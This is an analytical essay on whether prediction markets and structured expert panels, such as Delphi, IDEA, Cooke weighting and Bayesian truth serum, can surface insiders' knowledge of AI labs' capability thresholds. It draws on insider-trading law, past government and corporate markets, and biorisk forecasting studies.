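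A contract on a lab's capability threshold would probably be easier to classify as a swap than one on Google's most-searched person, because a lab's declaration about the threshold can delay a product that businesses are waiting to buy, or come just before a share offering, as Anthropic's did in November. But no court has ruled on a capability-threshold contract.

Wire fraud doesn't require a swap, but it requires the theft of property. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a former executive at a digital art marketplace who had traded on advance knowledge of which works it would feature on its homepage. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. Prosecutors in the Google case therefore devote much of their complaint to the advertising value of Year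 in Search. Google's statement that every employee could use the tool may help the defence argue that the data was less valuable than prosecutors say.

An AI lab's launch date would probably pass this test more easily than a safety result. A lab could lose customers if a rival learned its launch plans. It's less obvious what commercial value a lab gets from keeping secret that its model helped novices plan a biological attack, especially if the lab intended to publish the finding anyway.

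The two best-known bills in Congress on the subject would do little about AI labs, and neither would stop an OpenAI engineer from betting on a model release. Representative Ritchie Torres's H.R. 7004 would stop federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on non-public information. The DEATH BETS Act, which Representative Mike Levin and Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would ban contracts on war, according to ForkLog.

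### What the exchanges and labs forbid

Polymarket has become less accepting of insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, as saying in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Polymarket now requires users to agree not to trade on inside information, and says it reported Van Dyke's trades to the authorities. Kalshi also bans insider trading, and its staff search social media and employment records for links between suspicious bettors and the events they bet on.

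In June 2026, Sidley reported that a leading platform would require some users to verify their employer before trading in riskier markets. That might stop an Anthropic employee from betting on Anthropic. It would be less effective against a contractor or outside evaluator, who could truthfully name a different employer, and it wouldn't stop an employee from tipping off a friend.

OpenAI prohibits staff from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were checking that their existing rules on share trading also covered these markets.

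These rules don't necessarily prevent a lab from letting its own staff trade. Rule 180.1 targets deception, and Mitts and Ofir note that trading on lawfully obtained commercial information without deception or fraud remains legal. An employee who bets with the lab's open permission isn't deceiving the lab. But the exchanges would have to change their rules, and a cautious lab would want the CFTC's agreement first.

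### Does the public benefit?

Hanson's case for letting insiders trade depends on the public learning something useful from the price. In the Iran case, one suspected insider first traded 71 minutes before the news, when the price was still 17%. Most people could not have used that information, but Iranian air defence officers might have if they were watching the accounts as closely as the copycat bettors were. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that such trades could expose military secrets, and the possible harm looks much larger than the benefit for operations like this one.

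As in Kyle's model, ordinary traders pay for the information through their losses. According to a summary of the Gómez-Cram study on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, the 67% of accounts classed as unlucky or unskilled bore all the losses, though most of that money went to people other than insiders.

Leaks about AI products do less damage, but they also tell the public less. Learning 40 hours early that OpenAI is launching a browser is little use to anyone except a competitor or a gambler. Early warning that a model may be able to break into hardened computer systems could greatly help the people who defend them. The argument for informed trading is therefore much stronger for capability thresholds than for product launches.

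However, insider trading can also weaken criticism inside the lab. If one of the employees who see Anthropic's unredacted risk reports bet on the contents and the market price revealed the result, managers would have a good reason to show the next report to fewer people. The public might learn of one declaration a few days early, but the next one might be less reliable because fewer employees could criticize the report behind it.

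None of the known AI trades has been identified as a bet on a safety threshold. The ones Unusual Whales described concerned product releases and Altman's job, the Google case concerned celebrities, and OpenAI hasn't said what its former employee bet on. This doesn't show that insiders would avoid threshold markets, because the threshold markets on Manifold used only play money.

Insiders could also profit from a safety finding without a threshold market. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its Astra model over cyberattack risks. An employee who knew in advance could have bet against an early release. Other traders might have seen the price fall, but couldn't have told from the price whether OpenAI had found a dangerous capability or was just short of chips.

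## Why did earlier markets for hidden information fail or stay small?

Long before Polymarket, governments and companies built prediction markets to collect knowledge scattered among experts and staff. Where anyone checked their accuracy, these markets usually forecast at least as well as the official sources. Even so, most closed within a few years, and one never opened.

### The Policy Analysis Market

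The US Defense Department cancelled the Policy Analysis Market in July 2003, before its first trade. DARPA, the department's research agency, had been funding work on prediction markets since 2001. Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, describes its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, quarter by quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

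The designers struggled to get people to trade. In an early simulation, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". An automated market maker solved part of the problem. In laboratory tests with one, six traders could set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. But a market maker needs a subsidy. The team had budgeted $50,000, or about $500 for each of roughly a hundred basic markets, so it limited bets to a few tens of dollars.

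The team considered running the market inside government, where the people with secret information worked. It dropped the idea because moving money between agencies raised legal problems and no agency was keen enough to take part. Instead, it planned to start in September 2003 with a hundred testers, each given $100, and open the market to the public in January.

On July 28, two senators complained that the project would let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The defense secretary announced its cancellation the next morning. Hanson says the accusation was false and that nobody from Congress asked whether the team could drop the offensive parts. But the plans included a market on the total number of Westerners killed by terrorists, and a sample screen on the website showed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as a possible topic. Even IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A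 Bettor Future* (2003), which credited prediction markets with a very good record, called the project a "betting pool for future terrorism events".

The market might have ended anyway. The Senate had already voted to cut off funding for the DARPA office that ran it, because of privacy concerns about a different project.

### The intelligence agencies' classified market

In 2010, US intelligence agencies opened a market on their classified network. Traders used points instead of money, which avoided conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. Several hundred took part regularly, so this market had far more traders than any of Manifold's questions on AI thresholds.

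Researchers tested the market's accuracy by posting 99 forecasts from 41 high-quality intelligence reports as questions on it. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports' by 42.

Both sources overestimated how likely events were to happen. The market gave 35 events probabilities between 20% and 40%, and only four happened. It gave another 15 events probabilities between 60% and 80%, and only four of those happened.

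The market's lead over the reports may also come partly from the method used to compare them. The probabilities that the analysts took from the reports had an average Brier score of 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But the analysts' own forecasts, written down before they opened each report, were about as accurate as the market's. So the reports may have been badly wrong, or their wording may just be very hard to turn into numbers.

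The market closed because no agency wanted to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA, the agencies' research arm. IARPA decided that running a finished system wasn't its job, and funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total, or about one citation for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts.

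Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or about IARPA's related forecasting tournament. They sorted the answers by the obstacles mentioned:

- bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts: 60%
- decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities: 56%
- doubt or ignorance about how accurate the forecasts were: 48%
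- difficulty of use: 8%
- distrust of an unfamiliar method: 8%

The percentages are a rough guide to why this project ended, because the main question was how to make such projects permanent. The comments are more revealing. One interviewee thought mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes. Another said high-stakes decisions rarely depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. A former analyst had assumed the traders were bored colleagues who "did not have an actual job".

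### How much did secret access help?

While the classified market was running, IARPA also held a public forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it and labelled its top 2% of participants "superforecasters". In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, similarly claimed in *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) that superforecasters were "over 30% more accurate" than analysts with classified information.

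If that were right, secrets would seem worth very little to a forecaster. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb checked the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found the evidence much weaker than people had assumed.

The main source is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. It compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate, but its forecasts came from ordinary participants as well as superforecasters, and the project combined them in a more sophisticated way, giving more weight to people with good track records and then pushing the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

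That last step can improve a score even if nobody learns anything new. Each forecaster knows only part of the relevant information, so the average of their forecasts tends to be too cautious. Suppose a group's average is 70% for events that happen 85% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.15. Changing every forecast to 85% lowers the score to 0.1275, an improvement of 15%.

The project also ran an ordinary prediction market for its volunteers. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the US think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin report that the outsiders did about 10% better than the analysts in a fair comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

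Two Good Judgment directors, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, accepted that nobody had directly compared superforecasters with the analysts on the same kind of platform. They pointed out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column may have relied on other data. They stood by the 34.7% figure for the project's best method. In the tournament's next year, a superforecaster-only market did about as well as that method, which is indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too.

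Even if the outsiders and the analysts were equally accurate, the analysts' secret information could still have been useful. The outsiders had training in forecasting, and the secret information may have made up for the analysts' lack of training. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialities, as one reader of Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out. And a public tournament needs questions that ordinary people can research, and secret information helps least on those questions.

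In the study of 99 forecasts, the five analysts also made their own forecasts before and after reading a classified report. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be chance. These analysts already had access to secret material, so this shows only that one more report added little.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a better guide to questions about AI labs. IFP notes that US intelligence called the risk of invasion "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while forecasters on Metaculus didn't put it above 50% until mid-February. Leech and Yagudin chose this single case in hindsight, but it makes sense that secret information helped, because the answer depended on a plan that only a few people knew. An unpublished red-teaming result is also known to only a few people. A lab's managers know even more than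 a spy does, because they also decide whether to make a declaration.

### Markets inside companies

A company's employees can trade on its secrets without leaking them to the public. In the late 1990s, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott set up small experimental markets at Hewlett-Packard, mostly on printer sales. The markets beat the official forecast six times out of eight. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because markets only as accurate as the official forecast would do at least that well about 14% of the time.

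Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied much larger markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013). Google let all its employees trade between 2005 and 2007, on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to forecast weekly car sales and the popularity of new features. Koch chose 58 people to forecast prices, economic statistics and political events, and 57 of them took part.

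| Company | Traders | What the market competed with | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,465 | Product managers' estimates of demand | 27% lower |
| Ford | 902 | The official sales forecast | 26% lower |
| Koch | 57 | In-house experts' estimates of economic figures | 8–9% lower |

Ford's result is the most impressive because the company used its official forecast to plan production. It is also the least certain, since it is based on only 78 forecasts and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the competing estimates were by-products of setting up the market, and the experts may not have put much effort into them.

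Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, or $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford gave out a few $100 gift cards, and Koch only publicised the names of its best traders. These small rewards were enough because the traders risked nothing by taking part.

### Optimism among the people closest to the work

Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that contracts on a project finishing on time were overpriced by about 24 cents per dollar of payout. Traders were not too optimistic about outside events. The bias faded over the two and a half years of data, as experienced traders bet against it and weaker ones dropped out.

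Ford's market on new features had a worse problem in its first two weeks. Features with mixed support among employees traded at mid-range prices, but almost none of them won enough support from focus groups. The 2013 draft of the paper called this optimism too, but the abstract of the published version (2015) mentions an optimism bias only at Google.

Google's records also show that members of a project's team and their friends, who made about 10% of the trades, tended to bet on success and didn't reliably profit. Experienced engineers at headquarters who weren't on the project were less optimistic and made money. Team members may have been overconfident, or they may have wanted managers to see a price that implied the project would succeed.

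A market among a lab's staff could have the same problem, and it would be more awkward there because it isn't obvious which answer is good news. The team that trained a model might overrate its abilities, while the team in charge of its safeguards might want to believe the model was below the threshold. Google's experience suggests that the most useful traders would be technically skilled colleagues on other teams, but only if the lab let them see the test results.

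### What managers did with the answers

At a company meeting, a Google executive admitted missing the same hiring goal for six quarters in a row. The market had predicted the failures, and the executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Executives may not want an early measure of failure on record. They may also already know about the trouble and not want the rest of the staff to find out.

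Listed companies also had a legal reason to limit these markets. A price that combines employees' knowledge of an important project could itself be inside information, which might force the company to restrict staff share dealing or tell investors. Google avoided this by running no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. It also left out projects that were too secret to discuss across the whole company. Even so, its markets covered over 60% of its company-wide quarterly goals.

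Google's first prediction market faded after its founders left, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Schwarz (2024), in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, adds that US gambling law had blocked a plan to open it to the public. Google abandoned the market in 2011. Employees started a second one in 2020 that produced plenty of forecasts, but it was difficult to turn them into anything decision-makers could use. Anyone at Google could write a question for it, and *Mantic Monday* reports that this usually went badly.

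### Do prediction markets have natural customers?

For years, supporters of public prediction markets blamed the law for keeping the markets small, and they had some reason to. In 2022, for example, US regulators ordered PredictIt, one of the largest platforms, to close its US business, though it won a temporary reprieve.

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish disagreed in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an essay in Works in Progress, arguing that the main problem was a lack of demand. They divided traders in financial markets into three groups. Savers want their money to grow, gamblers want excitement, and "sharps" want to profit from knowing more than others. Shares suit savers because companies earn profits over time, but a prediction market only moves money from losers to winners, minus any fees. Gamblers like quick results and familiar subjects, and most policy questions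 offer neither. Without savers or gamblers to trade against, sharps have no reason to trade. Adverse selection causes the same problem in Glosten and Milgrom's model, and Whitaker and Mazlish add an explanation of why the uninformed traders are missing.

The platforms' growth in 2025 and 2026 seems at first to refute the essay by showing that the law mattered more than Whitaker and Mazlish thought. Customers arrived in large numbers once the legal barriers weakened, and Polymarket alone had 1.72 million accounts in the data that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied.

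But most of the new customers look like gamblers. Kalshi began offering sports contracts in early 2025, and these soon made up most of its trading. In *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026), Dan Schwarz starts from the assumption that the platforms are "casinos". Collier's interview with him, *Behind the scenes*, includes a discussion of why Metaculus, where nobody bets, seems to do better. So Whitaker and Mazlish were too pessimistic about how large the platforms could get, but their explanation of who trades has held up well. A football match ends in a few hours and millions of people have an opinion about it, neither of which is true of a contract on whether Anthropic will declare a weapons threshold met by 2028.

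Markets on OpenAI's product launches are somewhere in between. The suspected insiders could bet on the browser launch only because other people took the other side, so some gamblers will bet on AI companies when the product is famous and the deadline is close. A threshold contract might attract them for a few weeks after a lab says it can't rule something out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. There would probably be very little trading in the months before, when a warning would be most useful.

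### Which problems would an AI threshold market have?

A lack of traders would be the most serious problem, but probably not the only one.

A market on AI labs would face nearly the same problem with the cost of settling questions. The Policy Analysis Market's designers had hoped to cover the whole world, but they cut back to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, charged so much to judge what had happened in each country. Judging whether a model crossed a threshold takes specialists, access to the lab and, going by METR's review, several months.

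Legal bans would now affect lab insiders rather than market operators. In 2003 or 2011, it was hard for anyone in the United States to run a public market for real money. Today an exchange could probably list a threshold contract, but its rules would exclude the lab employees who know the answer, so only outsiders without that information could trade.

Political offence is a smaller danger for a private exchange than for a government sponsor. Polymarket has survived offering contracts on a war, which are much more shocking than a contract on whether a lab publishes a statement. If a government agency sponsored the market, two senators could easily attack it for taking bets on whether an AI can help build a biological weapon, and a single official could cancel the funding overnight. The agency could reduce this risk by showing members of Congress the exact questions before launch, which might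 also have helped in 2003.

A lab's managers could close an internal market but not a public one, although they could forbid their staff to trade in the public one. Anthropic's lawyers would now have the same reason as Google to close an internal market. Anthropic held its share offering in November 2026, so investors might want to know if a staff market showed a 70% chance that a model had crossed a threshold.

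The classified market had no owner, but that problem would be easier to avoid in a market on AI. Governments and safety researchers already want to know when models become dangerous, but someone has to be responsible for acting on the price. The officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed largely agreed that a forecasting platform needs a senior "champion" who asks to see its forecasts. For AI, this could be the head of a government testing body who promises in advance to request a meeting with a lab whenever the price passes, say, 40%.

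Koch's market avoided most of these problems. It had only 57 traders and paid them nothing, but they made an average of 220 trades each, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no bias in its prices. A senior manager had started it, partly to teach colleagues to think in probabilities, and chose the participants personally. Its questions were about public events such as commodity prices, so nobody had to reveal a secret or predict a colleague's failure. A lab or regulator could also invite selected participants, but they would need permission to use what they know. An organiser that had picked experts and cleared them to speak could just ask them for their probabilities. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that US intelligence take a similar approach, using a platform that combines people's forecasts directly instead of another market.

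## What can structured questioning of experts recover?

A panel of experts doesn't need anyone to take the other side of a bet, so it can work with a dozen people, whereas a market that small would have almost no trading. The organiser picks the experts, asks them for probabilities and usually pays them for their time. The hard parts are deciding how much the experts should influence one another and how to combine their probabilities into one forecast.

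### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to make forecasts for the US military. As *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes it, every expert reads the same briefing, works alone, and writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of agreements, disagreements and the outliers' reasoning. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers converge.

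Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one. But people may also converge because they are tired or don't want to be the odd one out, and the final numbers will then look more certain than they should.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi that doesn't aim for agreement. Experts make a private estimate, discuss the question as a group, then make a second private estimate. The organiser combines only the second set. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

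For each quantity, an IDEA panellist gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. People tend to be overconfident when asked for a 90% range, and letting them choose their own confidence level reduces the problem. The organiser can then rescale everyone's range to the same level. If an expert's best guess is 30% and they are 60% confident in a range of 10% to 60%, their rescaled 90% range extends one and a half times as far on each side of the best guess, from 0% to 75%.

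AI researchers have used IDEA to estimate how much models help cybercriminals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives an example question: if a certain task is the hardest a model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop a given type of malware? By repeating the question with harder and harder tasks, the organiser gets a table that converts test scores into probabilities. Outsiders can use the table whenever a lab publishes a score.

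Structured questioning is slow, and qualified people are scarce. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and written reasons, for one type of ransomware attack alone. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in an expert workshop thought that meaningful estimates require people who understand both the danger in question and AI development.

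The workshop discussed using superforecasters, or language models that play the part of experts, as substitutes. *Scalable Delphi* tests the use of language models, which would make panels cheap enough to repeat as threats change. But neither superforecasters nor language models trained on public documents have access to a lab's unpublished results.

### Cooke's weighting by performance

In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, each expert's influence depends on how well they do on a test. The organiser asks "seed" questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, and the true answer should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

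To measure calibration, the organiser calculates how far the results are from those percentages:

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the expected share of answers in bin *i* and *sᵢ* is the actual share (an empty bin adds nothing). With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*ND*, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

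An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures information:

*Information* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*), averaged over the questions

Here *rᵢ* is the share of the plausible range that bin *i* covers. Narrower ranges score higher on information. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts with calibration below a cutoff get no weight.

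The next table shows three invented experts after ten seed questions, with a cutoff of 0.05. Each expert always gives a median of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | 90% range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 20 to 80 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 38% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 35 to 65 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 62% |
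| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.01 | 45 to 55 | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0% |

Expert B gets the most weight because B's ranges are half as wide as A's, even though A is better calibrated. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of them missed the true value. If A, B and C now put the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold at 20%, 40% and 90%, the simple average is 50%, while the average using Cooke's weights is 32%.

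Ten questions are a small test, though. If one more true answer had fallen below B's range, B's calibration would have dropped to 0.10, B's weight to 34% and the combined forecast to 27%.

Good seed questions about AI labs would also be hard to find. They should resemble the real question, and the best ones might be about unpublished test results from earlier models, which only a lab can supply. Panellists who work at that lab may already have seen the answers, and would then get a high weight for their access rather than their judgement. That might be acceptable if the same access helps with the real question, but the high weight wouldn't show that they can interpret evidence nobody has seen.

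### Averaging probabilities or odds

Without seed questions, organisers usually give all experts equal weight, but they still have to choose how to average their forecasts. They can average the probabilities, or they can convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), take the geometric mean of the odds (the *n*th root of their product, for *n* experts), and convert the result back to a probability.

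The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds matters a lot when the risk is small. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, with a lower quartile of 0.005% and an upper quartile of 1%. If three experts had given those numbers, the average of their probabilities would be 0.44%, mostly because of the expert who said 1%, while the geometric mean of their odds would give 0.11%.

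If new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, the geometric mean of their odds changes by that factor too. Suppose two experts give 10% and 50%, and a new test result triples their odds, moving them to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 25% before the result and 50% after it, which is the same change as tripling the combined odds. The average of their probabilities moves from 30% to 50%, whereas tripling the combined odds would give 56%. The drawback of using the geometric mean is that a single expert who says 0% makes the panel's forecast 0%.

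Many organisers use the median instead of the mean, since extreme answers hardly affect it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a paper on an AI forecasting system, compared the two on the same set of questions. For the general public, the median had a Brier score of 0.145 and the mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.111 for the median and 0.112 for the mean.

None of these averages recovers much of what a lone insider knows. If nine outsiders say 5% and an insider who has seen the test results says 95%, the mean probability is 14%, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, and the median is 5%.

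### Bayesian truth serum

Cooke's weights and accuracy prizes both need questions with answers. Whether a model really crossed a vaguely worded threshold may never have an agreed one. For such cases, Drazen Prelec of MIT published a scoring method in 2004 called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer *k* scores:

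ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + *α* Σ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *yⱼ* is this respondent's own prediction for answer *j*. The organiser chooses a positive value for *α*. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second penalises bad predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

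Suppose a lab asks 100 employees whether its model has crossed a threshold. Thirty say Yes, but everyone predicted that 15 would. The first term is ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for those who said Yes and ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 for those who said No. With *α* set to 1, everyone also loses 0.07 for the poor prediction.

The scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes Yes expects Yes to be more common than the average respondent does, and so expects its actual share to exceed its predicted share. Prelec proved that answering honestly is a respondent's best strategy if everyone else does the same.

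The proof makes strong assumptions. The group must be large, and its members must start with the same beliefs about how opinions vary and differ only in what they have seen since. They must also care only about their expected score. A lab's safety and sales staff may not start with the same beliefs. Respondents could also agree in advance to say No and to predict that everyone will. With *α* at 1, the scores always add up to zero, so the group as a whole would lose nothing by colluding.

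The method was designed to get honest opinions, which can still be wrong. In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues proposed using the same data to find the right answer, by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Most Americans may think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it's Harrisburg also know that most people get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. Similarly, an employee who has seen a secret test result knows that most of their colleagues haven't. In the example, this rule would choose Yes, although 70 of the 100 employees said No.

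### How biology experts misjudged the date

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has run the most relevant panels on AI. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

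The median respondent didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. TIME reported that the institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025. After seeing them, the institute worked with the research group SecureBio to test human teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, April 22, 2025) discussed the underlying virology test.

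So no test had shown this result while people were forecasting. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so some version of the model existed inside the company at the time. An OpenAI employee with access to the virology questions might have been able to find out that "after 2030" was wrong. The experts had no such opportunity. They came from university biology labs, biosecurity workshops and think tanks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

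TIME ran the story under a headline saying that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The experts had said 1.5% if a model beat virologists by early 2026, and that condition was then met. Part of the increase in their forecast may reflect other advances in AI rather than the model's skill in virology, because an expert who pictures a model beating virologists that early is also picturing a world in which AI in general has advanced much faster than they expected. The experts might also have decided, on hearing the result, that the virology test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought.

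Some evidence suggests that experts did not raise their estimates fivefold. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after August 2025, when the o3 result had been public for months, and the median estimate for an outbreak was again 0.3%. They surveyed a different group and used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, you would expect a median well above 0.3% if experts had accepted a fivefold increase.

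The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Superforecasters and the wet-lab trial

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

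| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected the models to help, but the trial found no significant difference.

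Virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. Superforecasters are trained to start from how often people succeed at similar tasks, and novices with little instruction rarely do. But the ranking is uncertain, because none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between groups of forecasters was statistically significant, and the expected order appeared in a little over 75% of their simulated resamples.

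The trial was also small for such a rare outcome. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to five successes with the internet alone and four with the models. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the models might have helped a little, but even that rate would be below the superforecasters' 16%.

The two studies suggest that experts can err in either direction. They were too slow to expect a high score on a written test and too quick to expect models to help people with laboratory work. A panel asked about an AI lab's biological threshold would have to get both right, since the lab may base its decision on either kind of evidence.

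Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved much closer together. The respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the result, so part of this agreement may be the usual convergence of a Delphi panel.

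### What the largest AI panel leans on

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts about once a month since June 2025. The institute chooses whom to invite, whereas AI Digest's survey is open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

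One question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts with high forecasts most often cited a January 2025 remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed the remark.

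A hint like this is the only inside information most panellists can get, so it makes sense to use it. But many forecasts then depend on one sentence from someone with a product to promote, and if that sentence is wrong, averaging the forecasts won't cancel the error. The remark also concerned only the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, while the survey's question covered all the unsolved problems.

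Without a hint like this, panellists could be much too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey, closed on December 20, 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the small number of problems exaggerates the jump. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on December 11, so its staff could have known how strong the model was while others were still filling in the survey.

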